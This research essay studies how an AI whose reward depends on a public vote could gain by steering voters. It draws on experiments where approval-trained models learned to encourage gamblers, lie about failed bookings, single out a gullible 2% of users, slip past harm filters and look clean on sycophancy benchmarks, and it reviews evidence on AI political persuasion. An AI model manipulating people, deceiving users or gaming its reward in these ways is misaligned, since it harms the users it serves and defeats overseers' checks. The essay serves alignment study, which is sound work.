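The AI can influence the vote by doing its job well. Residents who like a newly repaved road may vote for more repaving, which creates the path action → city → opinions → mandate → reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, count a path as safe if it passes only through things the designers want the agent to improve. This path fails that test because it passes through residents' opinions. Yet voters ought to be able to judge the AI by its results, and a city probably wouldn't want to stop them. But the AI could exploit the same path by first repairing the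 streets of the residents most likely to vote.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also show how easily a diagram can omit an important variable. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about campus politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. A recommender system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to read its next article on national politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for the user's opinions, which the system never observes. Without that node, the diagram leaves out the path from recommendations through the user's opinions to later clicks, and every path from recommendation to reward looks safe.

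Choosing the nodes takes judgement, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that the right choice is often ambiguous. For instance, a person's beliefs and preferences may not separate cleanly into two nodes. In a city's diagram, turnout would be easy to forget because a reminder to vote doesn't change anyone's mind.

The recommender's reward function is fixed. It always rewards clicks, and changing users' opinions only makes clicks easier to get. But the city's AI can change its reward function, replacing a hard goal with an easy one. Its pothole photographs influence people, as the recommender's articles do, but they also change the AI's reward function, just as stepping on a tile does for the agent in the grid.

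The arrow from the mandate to the reward is therefore as important as the arrows leading to the mandate. Everitt and colleagues show that if something can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. That would be true of a vote that only provided evidence about a goal settled elsewhere. Here the vote sets the goal, so the AI may gain by changing the result.

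### What a leaflet is worth

Suppose the AI can send every household a leaflet in praise of smooth roads. The leaflets cost 0.5 points and raise the chance of a road mandate from 0.5 to 0.6. Without them the AI expects 5.5 points, and with them it expects

$$0.6\times10+0.4\times1-0.5=5.9$$

A standard agent sends the leaflets, for an expected score of 5.9. The formal definition compares this with the expected score if the AI paid for the leaflets but the mandate came out as it would have without them, which is 5.5 − 0.5 = 5.0. The two scores differ, so the AI has a control incentive over the mandate. The difference of 0.9 is the most the AI could pay for the leaflets without lowering its expected score.

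The same diagram can lead to different behaviour with other numbers. If flood protection scored 6 instead of 1, the leaflets would add only 0.4 points and the AI would not send them. It would still have a control incentive, because it would gain from the same change in the vote if that cost nothing. The incentive would disappear only if both jobs scored the same or the leaflets changed no votes.

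The incentive also depends on how long the AI is scored. If it earned its score every year and the mandate lasted three years, the leaflets would be worth 2.7 points instead of 0.9. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives a starker example, in which an AI can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first attempt loses the AI 100 points because Bob objects, but each later one earns 100 because he now approves. Over three or more steps, an AI scored on Bob's approval at each moment does best by influencing him every time.

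Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a simple learning algorithm can discover this kind of investment. They trained a recommender to offer simulated users 30 political articles in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side made users more partisan. With left-leaning users, the recommender first tested their tastes and then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. This made them more likely to click on the left-wing articles that followed. The recommender manipulated every type of user except the centrist. This polarising effect is greatly simplified, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn to exploit such an effect but gives little evidence of how strong it is in real people.

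An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because a system may have too little data, training or ability to act on it, as Carroll and colleagues note. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-style computer tasks that offered a shortcut, usually a forbidden one. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). When the honest route was blocked, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version of the tasks.

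Using the standard agent assumes that training produces such an agent. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* instead helps predict which patterns of thought training will favour, using a causal graph of how a system's actions affect whether it gains influence once deployed.

### Side effects and intent

An AI can change a vote without having any incentive to do so. Suppose a second AI manages this year's roadworks and earns its reward only for finishing them on time. Its road closures cause traffic jams, and angry drivers vote for flood protection. In the diagram, a path runs from the AI's action to next year's mandate but does not continue to its reward, so the change in the vote is a side effect.

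A side effect can move voters as much as deliberate steering can, but the second AI has no reason to look for the closures that move the most votes. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the term "delicate state" for a part of the world that is hard to score and easy to harm by deliberate action, and they suggest political beliefs as an example. They propose rewarding an agent only for effects that bypass the delicate state. This removes the incentive to influence that state but does not keep it from changing. In their simulation, users' tastes drifted even when the recommender picked topics at random. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if opinions can withstand influence that isn't deliberate. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that this may be roughly true of political beliefs, since people hear arguments from many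 directions.

Intent is a narrower idea than incentive because it concerns the reasons for what an agent actually did. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. If he were sure of the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

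The leaflets show the same contrast between intended and unintended effects. If the chance of a road mandate were going to rise to 0.6 anyway, the AI would save the cost of the leaflets and expect 6.4 points, which is better than the 5.9 it expects from sending them. It therefore intended to shift the vote. The leaflets also litter the streets, but the AI did not intend this, because even if the litter were going to appear anyway, not sending the leaflets would still be worth only 5.5 points, less than sending them.

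Intent and control incentives have the same path test, so a diagram that rules out one rules out the other. In practice, an AI can still have a control incentive without the matching intent. An AI that sends leaflets only because it learned to copy a human campaign office's routine has a control incentive over the vote, but it does not send them to influence the vote. Intent also depends on what the agent believes, so an AI that wrongly thinks nobody reads leaflets cannot be sending them to win votes.

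Ward and colleagues adapted their test so that an observer can apply it without knowing an agent's beliefs or goals. The observer guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent's behaviour changes. When a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, about chewing aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 gave advice about the aspirin. By this test, it had intended to get an ambulance to the user. A city official could tell the AI that the mandate is already final and see whether it still orders the leaflets.

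The method can mislead if the added information changes something else. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably drew its attention to what the text was about, but a naive use of the method would suggest that the model had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Similarly, an AI that stops ordering leaflets after hearing that the vote is final might have stopped because the message made it suspect it was being tested.

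## What models do when trained on approval or votes

A causal diagram can show that an AI would gain by steering people, but finding out whether training produces an AI that does so takes an experiment. Most of the relevant experiments reward a language model for approval. Users rate its replies, and training makes the highly rated kind more common. One study rewards models for votes instead. In most of this work, other language models simulate the people, because training a chatbot on real users until it manipulates them would be expensive and hard to justify.

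### Ratings from simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on four kinds of conversation. Until then, the model's safety training had kept it almost entirely well behaved.

| Conversation | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
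| Therapy | A user struggles with gambling, drinking or another harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Say the booking went through |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | A user's question reveals their opinions | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

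Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers collected 160 conversations, treated the ten highest-rated as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-down, and trained the model to write more like the first ten and less like the second. The next round used the updated model.

Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. A safety-trained model rarely encourages a gambler, but some of its replies are slightly more indulgent than others, and if those get the best ratings, the next round starts from a more indulgent model. In one conversation after training, a pharmacist was considering selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the stock so that nobody would notice.

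Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. But some of the set-up is artificial. The booking tool always fails, and in the advice conversations, users who take up the harmful activity enjoy it and rate the chatbot highly.

### Finding the 2%

It is also unrealistic for every user in therapy to reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two types. Most now rated sound advice highly. The rest were "gameable", meaning the model could get good ratings from them by harmful means. Each conversation opened with notes on the user's background, which for gameable users hinted that the person was gullible or relied too much on the chatbot.

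Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their bad habits while advising everyone else properly. Treating the two groups differently scored best, because gameable users rated the encouragement highly and the other 98% would have disapproved of it.

The model learned to target users from even subtle or irrelevant clues. In one variant, the two types of user differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit users who liked red even faster than it had learned to exploit gullible users. In another, both types opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer the user's type from the conversation. It made more mistakes, but 75% of its conversations with gameable users still turned harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

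An AI that runs a city's services would have better clues than favourite colours, such as addresses, past complaints and the tone of people's letters. Whether it could change voters' minds is a separate question. If it could, switching 2% of voters would reverse a 51–49 result while the other 98% saw nothing odd.

A city might therefore consider hiding residents' details from its AI. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns without information about what each user wants. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, to give emotional support, rewarding it based on simulated users' feelings. The share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong varied from 0% to 50%. The researchers then gave the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged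 half of the posters to be at fault.

For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, the model cleared at-fault posters 3 to 4 points more often. The rise was similar for posters who explicitly asked for honesty (11 points) and those who made no request (13 points). When the model could see each user's goal during training, it singled out the validation-seekers, as in the therapy experiment, and cleared at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault.

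Hiding residents' details would thus probably replace targeted steering with steering aimed at everyone. That is some improvement, because opponents can answer a message that the whole city has seen, but it doesn't change the incentive to steer.

### Safety data, filters and larger models

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety examples into the training data, but it hardly declined, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped, but even when the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, the chatbot could learn bad behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

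The booking assistant got around the filter by discouraging users from booking at all instead of lying about failed bookings. Users who no longer want a ticket have less reason to complain about not getting one. For instance, the assistant asked users whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Ordinary tests would not have caught much of this. On benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as before, and the model that targeted 2% of therapy users showed no difference. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behaviour. The researchers also gave the therapy model a private scratchpad, where it usually justified its harmful replies as being for the user's own good. They could not tell whether these notes reflected what actually produced the replies, which makes them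 poor evidence of intent.

Larger models exploit users less in some settings and more in others. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models on versions of the therapy, advice and politics conversations in which half the users were gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the gameable half. In therapy, larger models exploited those users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). In advice and politics, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72.

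To find out why, they changed the advice conversations step by step until they resembled therapy. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. When they also removed the differences in writing style between the two types of user, the pattern came close to the one in therapy. Larger models seem better both at acting on an explicit reason for caution and at noticing that someone's tone invites flattery. A city's AI that reads residents' letters in the role of a helpful assistant seems closer to the advice case.

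Safety training appears to give some protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. But the largest of the study's 11 models had 14 billion parameters, and all of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how the leading models of 2026 would respond to the same training.

### Campaign speeches for 20 simulated voters

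El and Zou (2025) used votes as the reward in *Moloch's Bargain*. They gave a model the biography of a congressional candidate and told it to write a one-paragraph speech that was compelling but faithful to the biography. The model wrote two speeches for each of 1,024 candidates, and 20 simulated voters chose between them. Both speeches came from the same biography, so only differences in the writing could affect the vote.

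GPT-4o-mini simulated all the voters, each from a short character sketch. Some of the characters come from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who lives in Kansas and wants to get back to her aunt and uncle.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the speech that the majority preferred and the reasoning it produced before writing it, and learns nothing from the losing speech. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each voter thought of the two speeches. These comments can include details that a win or loss doesn't show, such as a voter liking a speech's opening but disliking its slogan. They then compared each trained model with its untrained version in head-to-head contests on 1,024 new candidates.

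| Model and method | Win rate against the untrained model | Speeches with "disinformation" | Speeches with populist language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

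The paper's summary says that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from two different models. Llama trained with text feedback gained the 4.9 points. Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning showed the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric, and it gained only 2.4 points. Both increases are relative, and disinformation started from a low base, so the 22.3% amounts to about 13 more speeches in 1,024.

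A larger model, GPT-4o, flagged a speech as disinformation if it contained any figure missing from the candidate's biography. This test caught true statistics as well as invented ones, and missed lies that contained no numbers. The populism check looked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people". In one example, the untrained model called a candidate a defender of the Constitution, while the trained model described him as opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution".

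The populism result held up better than the disinformation result when El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language rose by 19.3% on average across models and methods. Disinformation did not rise on average, and it fell by 12% when Qwen was trained with rejection fine-tuning.

No real voters judged the speeches, but El and Zou did test a model trained to write sales pitches on people, who preferred its pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, which rejected the election data as unsafe. That safeguard doesn't apply to models that anyone can download and train themselves, as El and Zou did with Qwen and Llama.

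These effects are small and come from a crude simulation. Still, rewarding the models for votes from the main set of voters made them add more unsupported figures, even though they had instructions to stay faithful to the biography. If a city's AI earned its reward from votes, an instruction to be truthful would be weak protection.

### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Simulated users don't react quite as people do. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two and found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while human users were less sycophantic than the models. In human conversations, sycophancy on one side also led to more on the other. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic when the user became more so. Simulations could therefore understate what happens in a long conversation as easily as exaggerate it.

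Meta has tested a mild form of training on approval with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly on the heart emojis that users leave on replies from Meta's chatbot. They kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, varied the weight on hearts, and tried each version on at least a million prompts. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them (0.128% of messages, up from 0.1%), but its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

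The model also said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%, sometimes to users who had shown no sign of leaving. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. A version with a third of the weight on hearts got 9.7% more hearts without the repeated goodbyes. Tuning the weight evidently helps, at least when the developers can spot the behavior.

OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on the 28th. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

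The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that together these changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the ratings are one likely cause among several.

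Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and later called that the wrong decision. A city would make the same mistake if it trained its AI to please residents and then checked it with a satisfaction survey.

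*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for Anthropic's Claude and found that users tended to rate conversations favourably, at least in the short term, even when those conversations had the potential to disempower them. Training on such ratings could reward the model for having more conversations of this kind.

### Rewarded for the vote, not for the work

None of these models had to carry out a decision that people had made. El and Zou's models were rewarded as soon as voters picked a speech, and the chatbots were rewarded when a user reacted. The 2026 follow-ups by Zhang, Eshuijs and their colleagues also used approval. The city's AI gets no reward for the vote itself, and gains from steering it only because the vote decides which job the AI will do.

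Every model in these experiments had a fixed goal, so its learning process was uninfluenceable in Armstrong and colleagues' formal sense, like that of the agent that is certain to be scored on its teacher's smiles. The experiments therefore can't show whether making a vote unriggable would change an AI's behaviour. They are evidence for the more general claim that ordinary training can turn an incentive to influence people into actual influence, even in a model that starts out well behaved.

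A model trained on approval also moves towards its audience's views. The political chatbot learned to agree with both socialists and the alt-right, and it had nothing to gain by converting either. An AI that had to do whichever job residents chose would gain if they chose the easier one. To get that result, it would have to change the minds of residents who wanted a levee, and a test for flattery might not detect that.

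This kind of steering is probably also harder to learn. A chatbot gets its rating after one or two replies, whereas the city's AI would have to connect a leaflet with points earned months later, after a vote and a season of roadworks. When Williams and colleagues extended training to as many as ten turns, it became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm over the shorter version. They expect this to become less of a problem as training methods improve. For now, the clearest cases of agents learning to change people in order to get more reward later come from much simpler systems, such as Kasirzadeh and Evans's news recommender.

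The booking assistant is the example most like the city's problem. The model could not make the booking or lie about it, so it tried to change what the user wanted, much as the city's AI might talk residents out of flood protection. But the model's reward was still the user's rating, and it would have earned nothing extra for doing well at whatever the user chose instead.

In a direct test, simulated residents would vote on whether a model should work on roads or do another job. The model would write to the residents before the vote, carry out the winning job, and be rewarded only for how well it did that job. Roads would be the easier job in half the runs, and the two jobs would be equally hard in the other half. If the model's messages favoured roads only when roads were easier, that would show the model was choosing its own goal.

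## Changing what voters think

An AI that would gain if a city voted for roads only has to change enough votes to change the result. How many that takes depends on how everyone else votes.

### Pivotal voters and small coalitions

If 90,000 residents each vote by tossing a fair coin, the margin (road votes minus flood votes) has a standard deviation of √*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. That is 300 votes here, so the result falls within 300 votes of a tie about two times in three. A voter is pivotal if everyone else splits evenly, so her vote decides the result. The chance of that is roughly √(2/(π*n*)), or one in 376.

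A group can have far more influence. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial studied collective coin flipping, in which many parties each contribute a random bit, a fixed rule combines the bits into one, and a coalition tries to bias the outcome. Under majority vote, a coalition of about √*n* of the *n* parties is enough to sway the outcome. If 300 of the 90,000 residents all vote for roads and the rest vote by coin toss, roads starts one standard deviation ahead and wins 84% of the time. About half of the 300 would have voted for roads anyway, so an AI could get this result by changing about 150 votes, or one in 600.

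Real electorates are much harder to swing. Most people lean one way, and even slight leans add up. If each resident has a 51% chance of voting for flood protection, it can expect to win by 1,800 votes, and a coalition of 300 will almost never matter. People also change their minds together. A flood scare or a dry summer pushes thousands of them in the same direction, so a forecast can easily be wrong by several percentage points however many people vote. In this city, an uncertainty of 4 points amounts to 3,600 votes, compared with the 300 that coin tosses would give. The number of votes also grows in proportion to the electorate, so in a city ten times the size the AI would have to change ten times as many votes to have the same effect on the odds.

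### What a one-point shift is worth

If the forecast margin for roads is *m* points with a standard deviation of σ, and the AI can shift the margin by δ points, the chance that roads wins is

$$P(\text{roads})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m+\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an even forecast (*m* = 0) and σ = 4, a one-point shift raises the chance from 0.50 to Φ(0.25), which is about 0.60. The same shift among coin-tossing voters would raise it to 0.999.

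Each voter who switches from floods to roads changes the margin by two votes, so a one-point shift requires only half a per cent of voters to switch, here 450 people. The leaflets praising smooth roads, which had the same effect on the odds, would have had to persuade 450 voters to switch.

The change in probability can serve as a measure of riggability. Armstrong and colleagues' definition gives only a yes or a no. Here the expected reward function moves from an even split to 0.6 *R*<sub>road</sub> + 0.4 *R*<sub>flood</sub>, so the vote is riggable by at least 0.1, and by more if the AI has a better policy available. By this measure, riggability depends on the state of the race as well as on the AI's powers of persuasion:

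| Forecast margin for roads | Chance of roads | After a one-point shift | Gain in the AI's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points ahead | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Even | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 4 points behind | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.6 |
| 8 points behind | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

### What ordinary campaigns manage

Human campaigners have the same incentive as the AI, but they usually change very few votes. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In both sets, the average effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate was zero. There were two kinds of exception. Some campaigns contacted people long before election day and found an effect when they measured it immediately, but it faded. Others changed votes when they faced a candidate with unusually unpopular positions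 and spent heavily on finding persuadable voters.

Advertisements do slightly better when people have to watch them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential election on 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 on a five-point scale, and the effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

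Campaigns can do better than the average advertisement by testing several. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments in which 51 US campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. Some advertisements worked somewhat better than others, but common theories of persuasion predicted poorly which ones would. A campaign therefore has to run experiments to find out, and an AI that talks to thousands of residents every week could run them continuously.

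Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect applies to general elections, where party loyalty settles most votes. Campaign contact had more effect in primaries and ballot-measure campaigns, where voters have no party label to go by. A choice between roads and flood protection is more like a ballot measure, so the estimate gives the city only limited assurance that campaigning won't change how people vote.

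### What a conversation with an AI can change

Experiments on AI persuasion use several units that are easy to confuse. An attitude point is one step on a scale from 0 to 100, and a person can move ten points without changing sides. A vote switch is one person choosing a different option. Vote share is an option's percentage of all votes, including those of people who never spoke to the AI.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature* in 2025, comes closest to measuring votes. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved their preference between the two by about 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. The pro-Harris model raised the share of its participants who said they would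 vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump model raised Trump's share by 1.4. Supporters of the candidate the model argued for also rated themselves about 2.5 points more likely to vote, on a 0–100 scale, as a result of the conversations. There was no significant effect on how likely the other candidate's supporters said they were to vote.

The effects on vote choice were larger in Canada, where the models gained 5.0 percentage points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre, though they did not significantly raise supporters' likelihood of voting overall. In Poland, people who had talked to a candidate's AI advocate were 6 to 9 points more likely to choose him than people who had talked to his rival's. That comparison combines the effects of both advocates, so it overstates the effect of either one alone. All these figures measure intentions that participants stated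 right after the conversation.

Views on policy questions move further. When Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits on the 0–100 scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British participants and 707 political issues. The leading models moved people's agreement with a statement by roughly 9 to 12 points. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

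Newer models appear to be more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between advertisements and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven later models and found that they were more persuasive than advertisements. In a second experiment, four of those models argued against what each participant already believed about immigration or the minimum wage. Grok 4 raised support for its side by 12 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 19.

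Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for cash prizes. The AI still moved attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. Of the people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

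| Experiment | Measure | Effect of AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US | Share choosing the candidate | 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points | None |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada | Share choosing the candidate | 5.0 to 7.2 percentage points | None |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration, August 2025 | Share supporting the policy | 20 percentage points | Advocate's short video: 13.5 |
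| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement from 0 to 100 | About 13 attitude points | Elite debaters: 8.3 |

The effect of such conversations on an election's margin is twice the share of voters who have one, multiplied by the share of those who switch sides. If conversations switched 5% of participants, as in Canada, the AI could gain a one-point margin by talking to a tenth of the city's voters. At the American rate of about 2%, it would need to talk to a quarter. Both figures assume that every vote the AI gains comes from the other side. Winning over an undecided resident would add one vote to the margin instead of two.

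### Volume of facts and loss over time

The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and found them about equally persuasive. An AI that made only true claims could still influence voters by choosing which ones to mention.

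The effect also wears off. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of it remained after a month, and in the 2025 study Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% remained. The 2026 study followed participants for five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 attitude points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An AI that had to influence a June vote would therefore gain much more from conversations in the last week of May than from the same conversations in January.

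### Whom to approach and what to say

An AI that can hold only a limited number of conversations can change more votes by choosing whom to talk to. Suppose that 9,000 of the 90,000 voters lean towards flood protection but are open to changing their minds, that a conversation switches 5% of them, and that nobody else switches. If the AI talks to 9,000 residents at random, it reaches about 900 of these swing voters and switches 45, which shifts the margin by 0.1 percentage points. If it can identify the swing voters and talks only to them, the same number of conversations switches 450 and shifts the margin by a full point. If the city decided by a majority of its wards, the AI could also ignore every ward that wasn't close.

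Human campaigns struggle to find swing voters, which is partly why Kalla and Broockman's exception was rare. A city's AI might find them more easily, as Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbots identified the susceptible 2% of their users.

Tailoring the argument seems to add little once the AI has someone's attention. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models participants' initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics as well. Across all methods, this added 0.43 attitude points, and no single method added more than one. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found no significant drop in vote switching when the model did not personalise its arguments. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a further study in which customised messages worked no better than a single basic argument.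 Conversations had no advantage in that study either, so the benefit of dialogue is less certain than the British results suggest.

A city's AI might know much more about residents than a few demographic details. It could know that a resident broke an axle on a pothole last winter, and mention it. The experiments don't rule out that such knowledge would help, but they give the city more reason to worry about whom the AI contacts than about how well it tailors each message.

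### Getting people to listen

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to take part. Chen and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that this leaves out half the problem, because a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimate that AI would persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. At those AI prices, the 450 switches would cost the city's AI between $21,600 and $33,300. But traditional methods were much easier to expand, so they conclude that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat.

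Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, similarly argues that holding someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves note that AI did best in text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and that these conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

The 2026 US midterm elections gave campaigns a chance to try. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) quoted a Republican operative who expected AI agents to phone voters and try to win them over. By October a growing number of campaigns were holding AI text conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. One was that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who described himself as "personally pretty against AI". The systems could hold thousands of conversations a day, and some tried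 to change people's minds. (Ordinary texts do a little for turnout, which they raised by 0.25 percentage points in 2018, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*.)

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded to the chatbot, and only 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if the chatbot had changed the minds of one in five of the voters who responded, about the same share as in the immigration experiment, only three or four targeted voters in a thousand would have switched.

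Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the national results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by around four points. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate. AI-generated advertisements are still a conventional form of campaigning, and many other things could have moved the vote or thrown off the polls. A polling error of that size could have hidden a Republican gain of a point or two. A randomised comparison between voters who did and didn't receive the AI's messages would be much more informative.

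### An AI that residents already use

Residents would come to the city's AI with questions about bin collections, permits and blocked drains, so it would have their attention before it mentioned the vote and wouldn't have to text strangers. About half of US adults already use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew survey figures in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

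Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to this case in a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for the chatbot's position had risen by the equivalent of one percentage point. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which raised support by 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

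The result is good evidence that covert persuasion does little to the average user. It is less reassuring for a close vote, because the city's AI could have the same small effect on very many people. If half the voters use it, half of those favour flood protection, and 1% of that group switch to roads, then 225 votes change sides. That shifts the margin by half a point and raises the chance of a road mandate from 0.50 to 0.55. If everyone used the AI, the chance would rise to 0.60. The true figures could be lower, because an effect of one percentage point is hard to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size. They could also be higher, because users would discuss roads and drains with a city's AI more often than they discuss economic policy with a general chatbot.

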